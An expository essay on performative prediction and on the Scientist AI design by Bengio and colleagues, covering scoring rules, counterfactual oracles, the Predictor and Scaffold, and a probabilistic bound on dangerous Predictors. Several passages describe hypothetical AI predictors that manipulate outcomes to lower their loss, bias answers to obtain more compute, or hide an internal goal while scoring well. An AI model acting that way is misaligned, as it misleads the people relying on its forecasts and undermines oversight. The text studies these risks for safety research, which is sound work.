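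A network that answers 0.5 to everything is consequence-invariant, so to get definite probabilities the design also requires an objective whose only minimum is the posterior. That posterior is definite only once somebody has chosen a prior and a dataset. Two laboratories with the same data but different simplicity priors would train towards different probabilities, and both targets would pass the symmetry test.

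## What happens when a prediction changes what it predicts

Suppose a newspaper prints the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run. If the number is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 0.1. If it is 0.5 or higher, many hurry to withdraw their money and the chance is 0.9. The editor wants to print the true probability, but it depends on what she prints, so either 0.1 or 0.9 would be correct if she printed it.

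A prediction is performative if publishing it changes the chance of what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lender who expects a customer to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts and predictions of share prices can also affect what they predict. If the probability of an event depends on the prediction published, there may be several predictions that would be accurate once published, or none. A world model then can't simply report "the true probability", and something besides the evidence may have to determine its answer.

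### One fixed point, several or none

The response function f(q) is the probability of the event if the forecaster announces q. An announcement q is a fixed point if f(q) = q, which means it is still correct after people react to it. A forecast of tomorrow's rain doesn't affect the rain, so f has the same value for every q, and that value is the only fixed point.

A continuous response function always has at least one fixed point. Since f(0) can't be below 0 and f(1) can't be above 1, the difference f(q) − q is positive or zero at q = 0 and negative or zero at q = 1, so by continuity it must be zero somewhere in that range. There is only one fixed point if, in addition, a change in q never changes f(q) by more than some fixed fraction of that change. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which generalizes the existence result.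 *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* recounts that they were answering Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1928 had denied that correct public predictions of this kind were possible.

If the probability of an outcome, f(q), does not vary continuously with the announced forecast q, there may be no accurate forecast to announce. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a stylised epidemic in which officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid infections is above 0.5. Distancing always prevents the infections, and without it they always happen. So f(q) is 1 for every q up to 0.5 and 0 for every q above it, and whatever the forecaster announces is wrong.

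The newspaper's response function jumps at 0.5 as well, but it jumps upwards, which leaves two fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a smoother bank run with three:

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these numbers would be correct if the forecaster announced it.

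### Why a false forecast can have the lowest loss

Even with a single fixed point, a forecaster who minimises her loss may announce something else. Suppose the event is a petrol shortage, and warnings send drivers to the pumps, so that

f(q) = 0.2 + 0.5q.

The only fixed point is 0.4. As with rain, the expected squared loss is the sum of an error term and an uncertainty term:

(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)).

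A weather forecaster can't change the second term, but this forecaster can.

| Announcement | Chance of a shortage | Loss from error | Loss from uncertainty | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The total is 0.2 + 0.1q, so the best announcement is 0. This is inaccurate because the chance of a shortage is then 0.2, but it keeps drivers calm, and a rarer shortage is easier to predict. Under log loss, announcing 0 gives an infinite expected loss because a shortage can still happen. The best announcement is then about 0.18, which leads to a true chance of about 0.29 and an expected loss of 0.64, compared with 0.67 for the honest announcement of 0.4.

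The incentive happens to favour full pumps in the petrol example, but it favours a bank run in Oesterheld and colleagues' example. Announcing a 0.1 chance of a run is accurate and has an expected squared loss of 0.09. Announcing that a run is certain has a loss of only 0.054, the lowest of any announcement, because it raises the chance of a run to 0.946. A forecaster could follow this incentive without wanting the bank to fail, as long as she wanted a low loss and understood how depositors would react.

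### Stable and optimal predictions

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish performative stability from performative optimality, which coincide in ordinary forecasting. A prediction is performatively stable if, once it is released, no other prediction would have a lower expected loss on the outcomes that follow. It is performatively optimal if no other prediction has a lower expected loss when each is judged on the outcomes that would follow its own release. In the petrol example with squared loss, 0.4 is stable and 0 is optimal. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable predictions are exactly the fixed points.

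The original illustration is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. For example, it might land heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2(q − 0.5), where q is the forecast probability of heads. A forecast of 0.75 is stable and correct, because the coin then lands heads 75 per cent of the time. The forecast with the best expected score is 0.83, although the coin then lands heads only 77 per cent of the time. The forecaster gains by overstating the chance of heads, because a higher forecast makes heads more common and the coin more predictable.

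Repeated retraining can find the stable prediction. Each time, the engineer fits the model to the outcomes that followed its last release, treating them as fixed. If she first announces that the probability of a petrol shortage is 0, shortages happen 20 per cent of the time, so she announces 0.2 next. The following announcements are 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, and the gap to the stable prediction of 0.4 halves each time.

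Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, which means curved at least as much as some fixed parabola, and if the outcomes are not too sensitive to the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states the condition as ε < γ/β, where ε is the sensitivity, γ measures how strongly the loss curves and β how smooth it is. For a single probability under squared loss, the slope of f must be less than 1 in absolute value. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge. In the Covid example, a prediction of 0 would lead to an outbreak, so the retrained model would predict 1. That prediction would prevent the outbreak, and the next one would be 0 again.

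Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal predictions are close together under conditions like those for convergence, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that even the only stable prediction can have the highest loss of all. Suppose that announcing a probability q gives an event a chance of f(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q. Retraining converges to the fixed point, 0.5, where the expected squared loss is 0.25. Every other announcement has a lower loss. The lowest is 0.10, which results from announcing either 0, which gives the event a chance of 0.1, or 1, which gives it a chance of 0.9. Anyone who chose between these models by their loss after release would reject the only one whose announced probability matches the event's actual chance.

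When there are several fixed points, retraining must also settle on one of them. In the smooth bank run, it settles at 0.1 if the first announcement is below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it is above. The procedure includes no preference about banks, but initialising the model at 0.7 instead of 0.5 would lead to a very different outcome for the bank.

### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

Squared and log loss both fail in the petrol example, but Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs a simple class of scoring rules that remove the incentive to manipulate within a particular model of yes-or-no questions. Oesterheld and colleagues allow a much wider range of response functions and find that the problem affects every strictly proper rule. For any such rule, and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function whose only fixed point is that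 probability but under which some other announcement scores better.

The proof starts from a world in which every announced probability q makes itself come true, so that f(q) = q. All announcements are then accurate, but their expected scores differ. Under squared loss, an accurate 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25 and an accurate 0.01 has one of about 0.01. Now suppose the world pulls every probability slightly towards one value, which becomes the only fixed point. If the pull is weak enough, the forecaster still does better by announcing a slightly inaccurate value with a good expected score.

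Oesterheld and colleagues also show that such errors are common. If we pick a smooth response function f at random from a broad class, the best announcement is almost surely not a fixed point unless it is at the edge of the range, where some outcome has probability 0. For a yes-or-no question under squared loss, they show that the error is at most L times the announcement's distance from 0.5, where L is the steepest slope of f. In the petrol example this bound is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the actual error is 0.2. Under log loss the error is at most about 0.22 × L, or 0.11, and the announcement of 0.18 produces an error of that size.

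The researchers also simulated questions with five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear response functions and found the best announcement for 948 of them. The average distance between the five announced probabilities and the resulting true ones was 0.10. Forecasts often have a great deal of influence in these toy worlds, so we can learn little from this figure about how large the errors would be for, say, inflation forecasts.

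For yes-or-no questions, an engineer who knows a limit on the slope of f can design a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a guarantee must make mistakes matter far more at some probabilities than at others. They compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. A network trained with such a rule might predict very poorly when the answer is near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecaster's influence is small, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence.

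All of these rules also favor some fixed points over others. The expected score of an accurate forecast is a convex function of the forecast, so a fixed point that lies between others never has the best score. In the smooth bank run, an honest forecaster's expected squared loss is 0.09 at the fixed points 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.24 at 0.6. She would avoid 0.6 and be indifferent between a 10% and a 90% chance of a run.

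### Asking conditional questions

We could change the question instead of the score. In the Covid example, Boeken and colleagues would ask for the probability of many infections with distancing and, separately, without it. The correct answers are 0 with distancing and 1 without. They stay correct whatever forecast the officials hear, because the forecast affects infections only through the decision about distancing. Climate scientists similarly project temperatures for several scenarios of future pollution.

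Boeken and colleagues call a question like this forecast-invariant, because the forecast doesn't affect the probability in question. They prove that, if we know only which variables influence which, we can be sure a correct conditional forecast exists if and only if the conditions block every route from the forecast to the outcome. Hudson, whom they quote, similarly argued in 2025 that a forecast changes the outcome through the actions people take in response, so conditioning on those actions removes the effect. If frightened people also stay at home without waiting for the officials, the question has to specify that too.

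Specifying in the question how people will react to a forecast doesn't work for some events. A bank run consists of depositors' reactions, so a question that specified them would already contain its answer. We could still ask how likely a run would be if the government guaranteed all deposits, but depositors would read that forecast too, and it might also have several fixed points, meaning different forecasts that would each be accurate if published.

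Conditional forecasts are also hard to grade, because only one condition comes true. Suppose officials must choose between measure A, which leads to many infections with probability 0.4, and measure B, which does so with probability 0.9. They adopt whichever gets the lower forecast. An honest forecaster gets them to choose A and expects a squared loss of 0.24. If she instead announces 1 for A and 0.9 for B, they choose B, and her expected loss falls to 0.09. Her forecast for B is accurate, and her false forecast for A is never tested because A is not adopted. Boeken and colleagues call such a forecast observationally correct but not counterfactually correct, and they prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can fail even when the question is forecast-invariant.

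They offer two repairs. When somebody makes a decision based on the forecast, one repair ties the forecaster's score to how well that decision turns out. A forecaster who gains when there are few infections has no reason to recommend measure B. But she now has a stake in the outcome, and Scientist AI's designers forbid this kind of training signal.

The other repair is to penalise the error in a forecast but not the uncertainty that remains. We can't observe this error directly, but we can sometimes estimate it. Suppose two similar towns hear the same petrol forecast q and respond independently. Let y₁ and y₂ be 1 for a shortage and 0 for none. The average value of (q − y₁)(q − y₂) is (q − f(q))². In the petrol example this is (0.5q − 0.2)², which is lowest at q = 0.4, so the forecaster no longer gains from keeping drivers calm. This method needs two independent outcomes for each forecast,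 and an election or a financial crisis has only one. It also gives every fixed point the same perfect score, so the newspaper editor would still have to choose between 0.1 and 0.9.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

The set-valued proposal is meant to take that choice away from the predictor. Its example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. If the predictor announced 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, that number would become accurate. Picking one would decide something about the founder's future on grounds that her question didn't supply, so the predictor should report a set instead.

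Readers might take the whole set of probabilities seriously, or only part of it, or ignore it and act as if they had received no answer. Each reaction leads to some probability of success, and to be self-consistent the set must contain exactly those probabilities. The Knaster–Tarski theorem, a result about order-preserving maps, guarantees that a smallest such set exists, and the predictor reports that one.

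The interval version is easy to calculate in simple cases. Suppose that without any forecast the chance of a petrol shortage is 0.3. Announcing 0.3 would raise it to 0.35, announcing 0.35 would raise it to 0.375, and so on towards 0.4. The reported interval therefore runs from 0.3 to 0.4. This shortcut works only if f is continuous and never decreases, and if announcing a range never causes a reaction outside the range of reactions to the individual numbers in it.

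If the forecast doesn't affect the event, the set shrinks to the ordinary probability. The rule also fixes the answer in advance, which leaves the predictor nothing to select and so removes one opening for a hidden goal. But somebody still has to choose the rule, and the startup example shows how much the answer can depend on that choice. In the paper's worked version, the startup has a 0.4 chance if nobody gets an answer. The smallest self-consistent set then contains the range from 0.10 to about 0.26 and scattered isolated points up to 0.4. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, because somebody who started at 0.4 and kept revising would drift down to 0.1. The paper also considers a rule that requires the set to include every number that would make itself come true, and that rule gives everything from 0.1 to 0.9.

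A set also influences its readers. Under the paper's formula for how the founder reacts, the startup has about a 0.22 chance of success if the smaller set is announced and 0.41 if the larger one is. The paper leaves open which rule is better. Whoever chooses the rule therefore changes the startup's chances by nearly a factor of two, even though the predictor has no discretion.

### Asking what would follow from each answer

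In Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues instead train the Predictor to answer questions of the form "what is the chance of y if the system released q?" For the petrol shortage, the answers are 0.2 if it released 0, 0.4 if it released 0.4 and 0.7 if it released 1. Because each question specifies the released number, the answer doesn't depend on itself, and the Predictor can estimate the response function without having to find a fixed point of it.

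Here, "if" refers to an intervention. Suppose the system tends to release high numbers for banks with bad accounts. A release of 0.9 would then be evidence that a bank's accounts were bad. The Predictor must ignore that evidence and treat the 0.9 as though somebody had typed it in. A number entered this way can change what depositors do next, but it can't change the accounts. Bengio and colleagues also require that no learning signal pass back to the Predictor through the released number.

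With the prior and the dataset fixed, the posterior for such a question is unique, so performative prediction doesn't prevent a world model from having definite probabilities. The plain question "will there be a run?" also has a definite posterior, but it depends on what the system is likely to release. If the Predictor assigns equal probability to releases of 0.1 and 0.9 for the newspaper's bank, the posterior probability of a run is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. That posterior is valid, but it would be a bad forecast to print, because printing 0.5 raises the chance of a run to 0.9.

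Interventional questions may be hard to answer well, because the system releases only one number each time it makes a forecast, and nobody observes what would have happened if it had released a different one. The set-valued proposal needs the same estimates, so it lists this difficulty among its open problems. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, harmless situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. How well lessons from those situations would carry over to a real bank run is an empirical question.

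### The Scaffold chooses what to release

Even if the Predictor knows the response function exactly, something has to decide which number to release. Bengio and colleagues give this job to the Scaffold, which should release a fixed point, meaning a number the Predictor would still give once people have heard it. If there are several, the Scaffold chooses among them by explicit, audited criteria, such as the lowest predicted probability of harm. The Predictor shouldn't favour any of them. The test for consequence-invariance includes relabelings that swap fixed points that are equally probable under the prior, so a Predictor that passes has to treat those fixed points alike.

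In the newspaper's bank example, a Scaffold whose designers had listed bank runs as a harm would release the 0.1 forecast. If the chance of a run without any forecast is 0.2, a Scaffold that withholds answers that raise the log-odds of harm by more than 2.5 would block the 0.9 forecast in any case. A criterion based only on accuracy would not distinguish between the two forecasts, since each would be exactly right if released.

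If there is no fixed point, the Scaffold can release a number that comes close to being one. In the Covid example, the closest is 0.5. Officials would then do nothing, many infections would be certain, and the prediction would be off by 0.5. If the Scaffold released 0.51 instead, officials would act and prevent the outbreak, and the prediction would be off by 0.51. A Scaffold designed to minimise error would therefore release 0.5, allowing the outbreak to gain one percentage point of accuracy. Preventing it requires a Scaffold that accepts the slightly larger error. Neither number is an honest forecast in the ordinary sense, so the designers have to decide how much accuracy is worth.

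### Has the goal moved, or only changed its name?

A critic can say that this design only renames the goal. The Scaffold selects between a world with a bank run and one without, using a detailed model of how people will react to what they read. The system as a whole then seems to pursue a goal, like the chess network combined with the code that picked its moves. Depositors who read "0.1" can't tell whether a network or fifty lines of code selected the outcome without a run.

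The two arrangements behave differently when somebody changes the goal. Suppose a speculator who has bet on the bank's collapse rewrites the Scaffold to release the fixed point with the highest chance of a run. It now releases 0.9 instead of 0.1, but the Predictor's estimates stay the same, as the chess network's grades did when the father used them to lose. In a network that had learned to minimise its loss after release, the preference for one outcome would be mixed into the forecasts, and nobody could replace it without retraining the network. Moving the goal to the Scaffold therefore makes it easier to replace. It also lets a regulator read the criterion and object to it, as she might well do if the rule reassured the depositors of a bank that ought to close.

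How much the Scaffold's goal can achieve depends on the number of fixed points. The petrol example has only one, at 0.4. A Scaffold free to release any prediction would announce 0 to keep shortages rare, but one that must release a fixed point can only announce 0.4 or stay silent, whatever it was built to prefer. In Bengio and colleagues' random walk, every probability between 1/4 and 3/4 is a fixed point, so a Scaffold built to prefer one position could keep pushing the marker towards it. That Scaffold would be a controller, and "choosing between fixed points" understates what it does. The critic is then largely right about the system as a whole, though not about the Predictor.

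The Predictor keeps some influence too, because its estimates determine which numbers look like fixed points. Suppose it wrongly reported that announcing 0.1 would lead to a run with probability 0.3. The only fixed point left would be 0.9, so the Scaffold would have to release 0.9 or nothing, and either would make a run more likely than releasing 0.1. Nobody would discover the mistake, because 0.1 would never be released. This is the same kind of error as the false forecast for measure A, except that the public can't see it. The question about 0.1 has one correct answer, so we can say that the Predictor got it wrong. But a predictor with a stake in the bank could still answer falsely, and whether the Predictor acquires such a stake depends on how its engineers train it.

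## How training can give a predictor a stake in its answers

The exact posterior has no stake in whether a bank survives, but engineers can't write it down and deploy it. They have to train a network to approximate it, and the result could match the old records well and still be biased towards a bank run. Training can produce this bias in at least four ways.

| Channel | What training selects | What carries the signal | What would block it |
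|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback from released answers | answers that make events easier to predict | outcomes that people's reactions have changed | grading only on outcomes that the answer couldn't affect |
| Choice between saved versions | versions whose errors happen to have useful effects | accuracy, sales or ratings after release | comparing versions on old data only |
| Imitation | the habits of people who write to get their way | the likelihood of their text | recording the text as something somebody wrote |
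| An internal optimiser | networks that search for outputs serving an aim of their own | the ordinary loss, which such a network keeps low | nothing direct |

Engineers can stop feedback and version choice from giving a predictor a stake in its answers by keeping the effects of released answers out of training. Imitation and internal optimisers can still give it one, since both can arise from training on a fixed archive.

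### Grading answers that people have read

Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a start-up that builds a machine to predict anything its customers ask about. The characters worry that the machine could become accurate by shaping events as well as foreseeing them. This could happen without anyone giving it that aim if the developers train it on results that its own forecasts have influenced.

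Whether the machine learns to shape events depends on how the developers use the results. In the petrol example, announcing a probability q makes the true chance of a shortage 0.2 + 0.5q. If a network announces 0.2, shortages happen 30 per cent of the time. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network in small steps that would have lowered its loss, and normally treats the recorded outcomes as fixed. The slope of the squared loss is then 2(0.2 − 0.3) = −0.2, which moves the announcement up, towards the accurate 0.4. But the expected loss after release is 0.2 + 0.1q, which rises with q, so a method that compares whole forecasters by their results after release will favour lower announcements.

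Choosing between saved versions is one such method. Suppose a company has one version that announces 0.4 and another that happens to announce 0.3. The second is inaccurate, because announcing 0.3 leads to shortages 35 per cent of the time, but its expected loss is 0.23, compared with 0.24 for the first. The company would need about 1,800 forecasts from each version before the expected difference reached two standard errors, so after a small trial it would be choosing almost at random. With a million forecasts to compare, it would choose the biased version nearly every time, and its engineers would believe that version was the more accurate one.

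David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike built a test for this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). In its simplest form, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its future self. At each step it can defect, which slightly increases its current reward, or cooperate, which increases its reward at the next step. With invented numbers, defecting might add 0.5 now and cooperating might add 1 at the next step. A learner trained only on the current reward should always defect.

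Krueger and his co-authors then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with altered copies of the best. Learners now often learned to cooperate, although no learner's own objective included the next step's score. This outer loop ranked learners by their scores over many steps, and cooperators score higher over that span (1 per step against 0.5 in the invented version). In a simulated recommender system, the outer loop also led to larger shifts in the users and their interests.

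The proposed remedy was to move the learners between copies of the environment, so that each one's choices affected the next learner's payoff instead of its own. The experiments show that an engineer who inspects only the inner objective can miss an incentive that comes from the outer loop. They used toy environments, so we can't infer from them how strong the effect would be in a large forecasting system.

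### Grading answers that nobody has read

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a different way to keep a predictor from gaining a stake in its answers in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), which Fornasiere and colleagues cite as a source for their own approach. An oracle here is a system that only answers questions. With a "counterfactual oracle", a random device occasionally seals an answer so that nobody reads it. The developers grade only the sealed answers, and people use the rest.

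Suppose the device seals one answer in 100. The oracle's expected loss is then 0.01 times the loss of its answer when nobody hears it. If the chance of a petrol shortage is 0.3 when there is no forecast, the best answer is 0.3. Announcing 0 to keep drivers calm would not reduce the oracle's loss, because drivers hear only the answers that aren't graded.

The method needs about 100,000 questions to produce a thousand graded answers, and a thousand of the people who asked get no reply, perhaps including somebody who urgently needed a warning. The answers also predict what will happen if nobody reads them. Drivers who read a forecast of 0.3 will raise the chance of a shortage to 0.35, so the published forecast is wrong even though the oracle did exactly what its developers rewarded.

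Sealing answers can also fail outright. If somebody acts on a sealed answer before it is graded, the old incentive returns. If the oracle can predict which answers the device will seal, it has no incentive to answer the other questions well, so the device should decide only after the oracle has answered. Using several oracles can also undermine the seals, because people may read one oracle's answer while another's is sealed. Two copies trained together could end up giving public answers that make each other's sealed questions easier.

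### Training on records that answers cannot change

Scientist AI's designers remove the interaction from training altogether. Bengio and colleagues forbid rewarding a Predictor for the consequences of its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or desired. Bengio (2025) explains why the ban includes predicted consequences in a recorded talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. A system that never interacted with the outside world during training could still model how engineers would react to its answers. If its objective counted future errors, it would have an incentive to give biased answers that led the engineers to provide more computing power.

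A fixed dataset meets much of the requirement automatically. A laboratory's temperature reading from last March stays the same whatever the Predictor answers, so the Predictor can lower its loss on that record only by predicting it better. Engineers must also choose between saved versions using tests based on the same dataset. If a released answer affects a bank, they may record what happened and use the record in a new training run, but the current run can't use it.

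The Predictor also has to answer questions about the future, for which there are no records yet. Bengio and colleagues suggest splitting the objective in two:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

J_past trains the Predictor's answers about the dataset D and what caused it, and J_future trains its answers about what will follow. The term sg, short for "stop-gradient", keeps the answers about the past fixed while training adjusts the answers about the future. Suppose the Predictor's forecasts of bank runs fit badly with its belief that depositors are nervous. Without the stop-gradient, training could reduce the mismatch by making the Predictor believe that depositors are calm. The stop-gradient prevents this, so only the records can change that belief. Bengio and colleagues haven't yet shown that this construction satisfies their formal symmetry condition.

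The ban applies to engineers, but customers also select predictors. If two laboratories both follow the ban and customers abandon the one whose forecasts upset them, the other laboratory's Predictor survives because of the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues want no deployment outcomes to influence the selection of future Predictors, but training code cannot stop customers from selecting them this way.

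### What a fixed dataset lets through

A language model can pick up writers' aims from a fixed archive of their text. Developers then usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. LawZero argues that training a model to please people teaches it to "care" about the effects of its outputs, which leads to flattery and unintended goals.

LawZero addresses imitation through contextualization, which turns each text into a record of who said what. This changes the question the Predictor learns to answer but keeps the text's information about people's aims. Bengio and colleagues argue that one could even recover an ordinary language model's predictions by asking the Predictor how likely the author's text was to continue with each possible word. To answer such questions well, the Predictor must still contain a detailed model of manipulative people. The designers hope to keep it from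 answering factual questions as such a person would.

An internal optimiser is harder to block. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) describes how a network may produce its outputs by running its own search for whatever scores well by some internal standard. That standard may match the loss on the training data but not elsewhere.

Networks can get good results for unintended reasons. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin it was rewarded for, and a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. The classifier was a pure predictor that relied on the wrong feature, but nothing suggests that it chose its outputs to influence what doctors did. An internal optimiser with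 a goal in the world would choose its outputs for their effects, and it could give accurate answers throughout training because accuracy served that goal. The loss can't distinguish it from an honest predictor as long as both give the same answers. Bengio and colleagues rely on an argument about probability to address this case.

### A bound on dangerous Predictors

Training involves chance, because engineers start from random weights and process the data in random order. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask how likely it is that the network at a given step of training is a dangerous one. Their bound takes four steps:

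1. The designers name a harmful event H and a limit, A_safe. A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind the Scaffold's filter would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. The exact posterior supplies the probabilities for this comparison.
2. They sort all possible Predictors into loss bands, which are narrow ranges of training loss. Predictors in the same band are about equally far from the posterior overall.
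3. They define R_shell as the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks come from random initialization.
4. They assume a number C_bad that limits how much training can raise that share. If C_bad is 1,000, the dangerous share of a band is never more than 1,000 times what it was at the start.

The chance of having a dangerous Predictor at any step is then at most C_bad × R_shell. The table gives an example with invented numbers and a C_bad of 1,000.

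| Loss band | Chance that the network is in this band | Dangerous share at initialization | Largest dangerous share during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.1 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Middle | 0.6 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Low | 0.3 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ |

Multiplying the second column by the last and adding the results gives a chance of at most about 0.000006. R_shell is 10⁻⁸, from the middle band, so the bound is 1,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.00001, slightly looser. The proof is the same sum in general form, with every entry in the last column replaced by C_bad × R_shell, and it uses the fact that the chances of the bands add up to 1.

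The inequality is proved, but whether the product is small is a matter of argument. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite. If R_shell were 10⁻⁸ and C_bad were 10¹², the theorem would still hold, but the upper bound on the chance of danger would be 10,000, which is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1.

Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt the assumption about C_bad. If training reaches the posterior, and the posterior is safe behind the Scaffold's filter, the system ends up safe regardless of which networks it passed through. But no real Predictor reaches the posterior, so this result doesn't cover the systems people will use.

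### How rare are coordinated errors?

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Bengio illustrates this with Go. If one move in 100 is good enough and a game takes 100 moves, a player who moves at random follows a winning strategy with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. He proposes using the negative logarithm of such a probability, here about 664 bits, to measure how agentic a system is.

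In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. Suppose severely harming 100 users takes 100 bad replies to each, and 1 per cent of the Predictors in a band would wrongly approve any given bad reply. If the errors were independent, the share that would approve all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They give the figure only to indicate scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

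Without independence, the figure can be far higher. A Predictor that underestimates slow psychological harm could approve all 10,000 replies because of that one flaw. If one Predictor in a million had the flaw, R_shell would be at least 10⁻⁶, no matter how many replies the harm required.

An appendix to the paper replaces the independence assumption with a geometric one. We can represent a Predictor's errors as an arrow with one coordinate for each question, so the arrows in a loss band have roughly equal length. Suppose there are a million questions, of which 10,000 matter for the harm. If the arrows point in all directions equally often, about 1 per cent of an arrow's squared length falls on those 10,000 questions on average. The chance that 2 per cent or more falls there is below 10⁻⁸⁴⁹, by the appendix's formula.

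The appendix includes the caveat that this rarity can disappear if the dangerous errors lie in directions that many networks share. There is reason to expect some of this because a useful network generalises, and changing its answer to one question also changes its answers to similar ones. Its mistakes about one lonely user are therefore likely to recur with others. The geometric argument seems much stronger for harms that need many unrelated mistakes than for harms that come from repeating one mistake many times.

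### Can training favour them by accident?

Winning Go strategies are extremely rare too, and training finds them easily. Bengio and colleagues attribute this to the signal about winning that Go programs get in training, and say that a Predictor's training contains no signal about harm. But a network trained only to predict strong players' moves gets no such signal and still plays far better than chance, because those players chose their moves to win. A network can therefore acquire a rare ability from its data. Contextualized records include many claims by people who play down dangers, and the argument depends on the Predictor learning to explain those claims without adopting them.

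Some kinds of selection have only a limited effect. If a company trains 20 Predictors independently and keeps one, it can raise the chance of ending up with a dangerous one by a factor of at most 20, whatever rule it uses to choose. A similar limit applies when customers choose among a handful of laboratories. No such simple limit applies to gradient descent, which makes an enormous number of small adjustments.

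It can also spread a trait that nobody rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, to track this in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores for its own outputs. If training changes only how often each kind of answer appears,

change in the average trait = Cov(w, s) / average of w,

where s is an answer's score for the trait and w is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's frequency before rescaling. Suppose half of a model's answers are thorough. Of the thorough answers 30 per cent are flattering, and of the others 10 per cent are, so 20 per cent are flattering overall. Training doubles the weight of thorough answers and ignores flattery. The covariance is 0.05 and the average weight 1.5, so the flattering share rises by 0.033, to about 23 per cent. In the paper's toy model, traits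 that correlated with the reward became more common and those with a negative correlation became rarer, although the reward function was the same throughout.

If the trait is being dangerous, C_bad has to limit accidental increases of this kind. The rise from 20 to 23 per cent is a factor of only 1.17. But suppose training concentrates on networks with a feature that one in a million had at initialization, and all the dangerous networks have it. The share of dangerous networks can then grow a millionfold without any signal about harm. It could also shrink, if the dangerous networks lack the feature. Bengio and colleagues propose comparing networks with similar losses to see whether the quantities that guide training, such as gradients and curvature, predict stand-ins for danger. If they do, C_bad may be large. Red-teamers could also refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous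 Predictors in one band, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim.

Other writers have used counting arguments to reach the opposite conclusion, that training is likely to produce scheming AI because so many possible schemers would behave well in training. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* holds that such arguments provide almost no evidence. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares them to the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare to have arisen by chance, since neither evolution nor training draws its results at random. Neither piece is about LawZero, and Bengio and colleagues do give the effect of training its own factor. The objection still matters, because it means rarity at initialization can reassure us only as far as we trust the estimate of C_bad.

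*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* raises a related objection to an earlier safety bound from Bengio's group. That bound holds only if the system considers an adequate world model, and the paper argues that nobody could enforce this condition without already having what the guarantee was supposed to provide. The 2026 bound has a similar weakness, because showing that training doesn't concentrate on dangerous Predictors would require knowing a good deal about where they are.

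### Knowledge that never reaches the answers

A network might represent a danger internally and still report a low probability of harm. AI safety researchers call the problem of getting a network to report what it represents "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. The problem is hard because people can grade only the answers they can check, so training may produce a network that reports what people would conclude instead of what it represents.

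Bengio's partial answer is to treat the Predictor as a classifier that outputs "true" when its probability is near 1, "false" when it is near 0, and "unknown" otherwise. He argues that, with enough data and computing power, its "true" and "false" answers will be right. It may still output "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer, but a cautious user can treat "unknown" as a reason not to act.

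Future harms are rarely certain either way, so Bengio would ask the Predictor about the probability itself. The statement "the posterior probability of harm is below 1 per cent" is either true or false, and the system could block any action for which the Predictor doesn't confidently affirm it. The 2026 paper counts it as a failure if, for example, the Predictor gives a statement a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9. It proves that such failures become vanishingly rare among the questions people ask, provided the Predictor converges to the posterior on those questions. The Predictor could still make a confident error on an unusual but important question.

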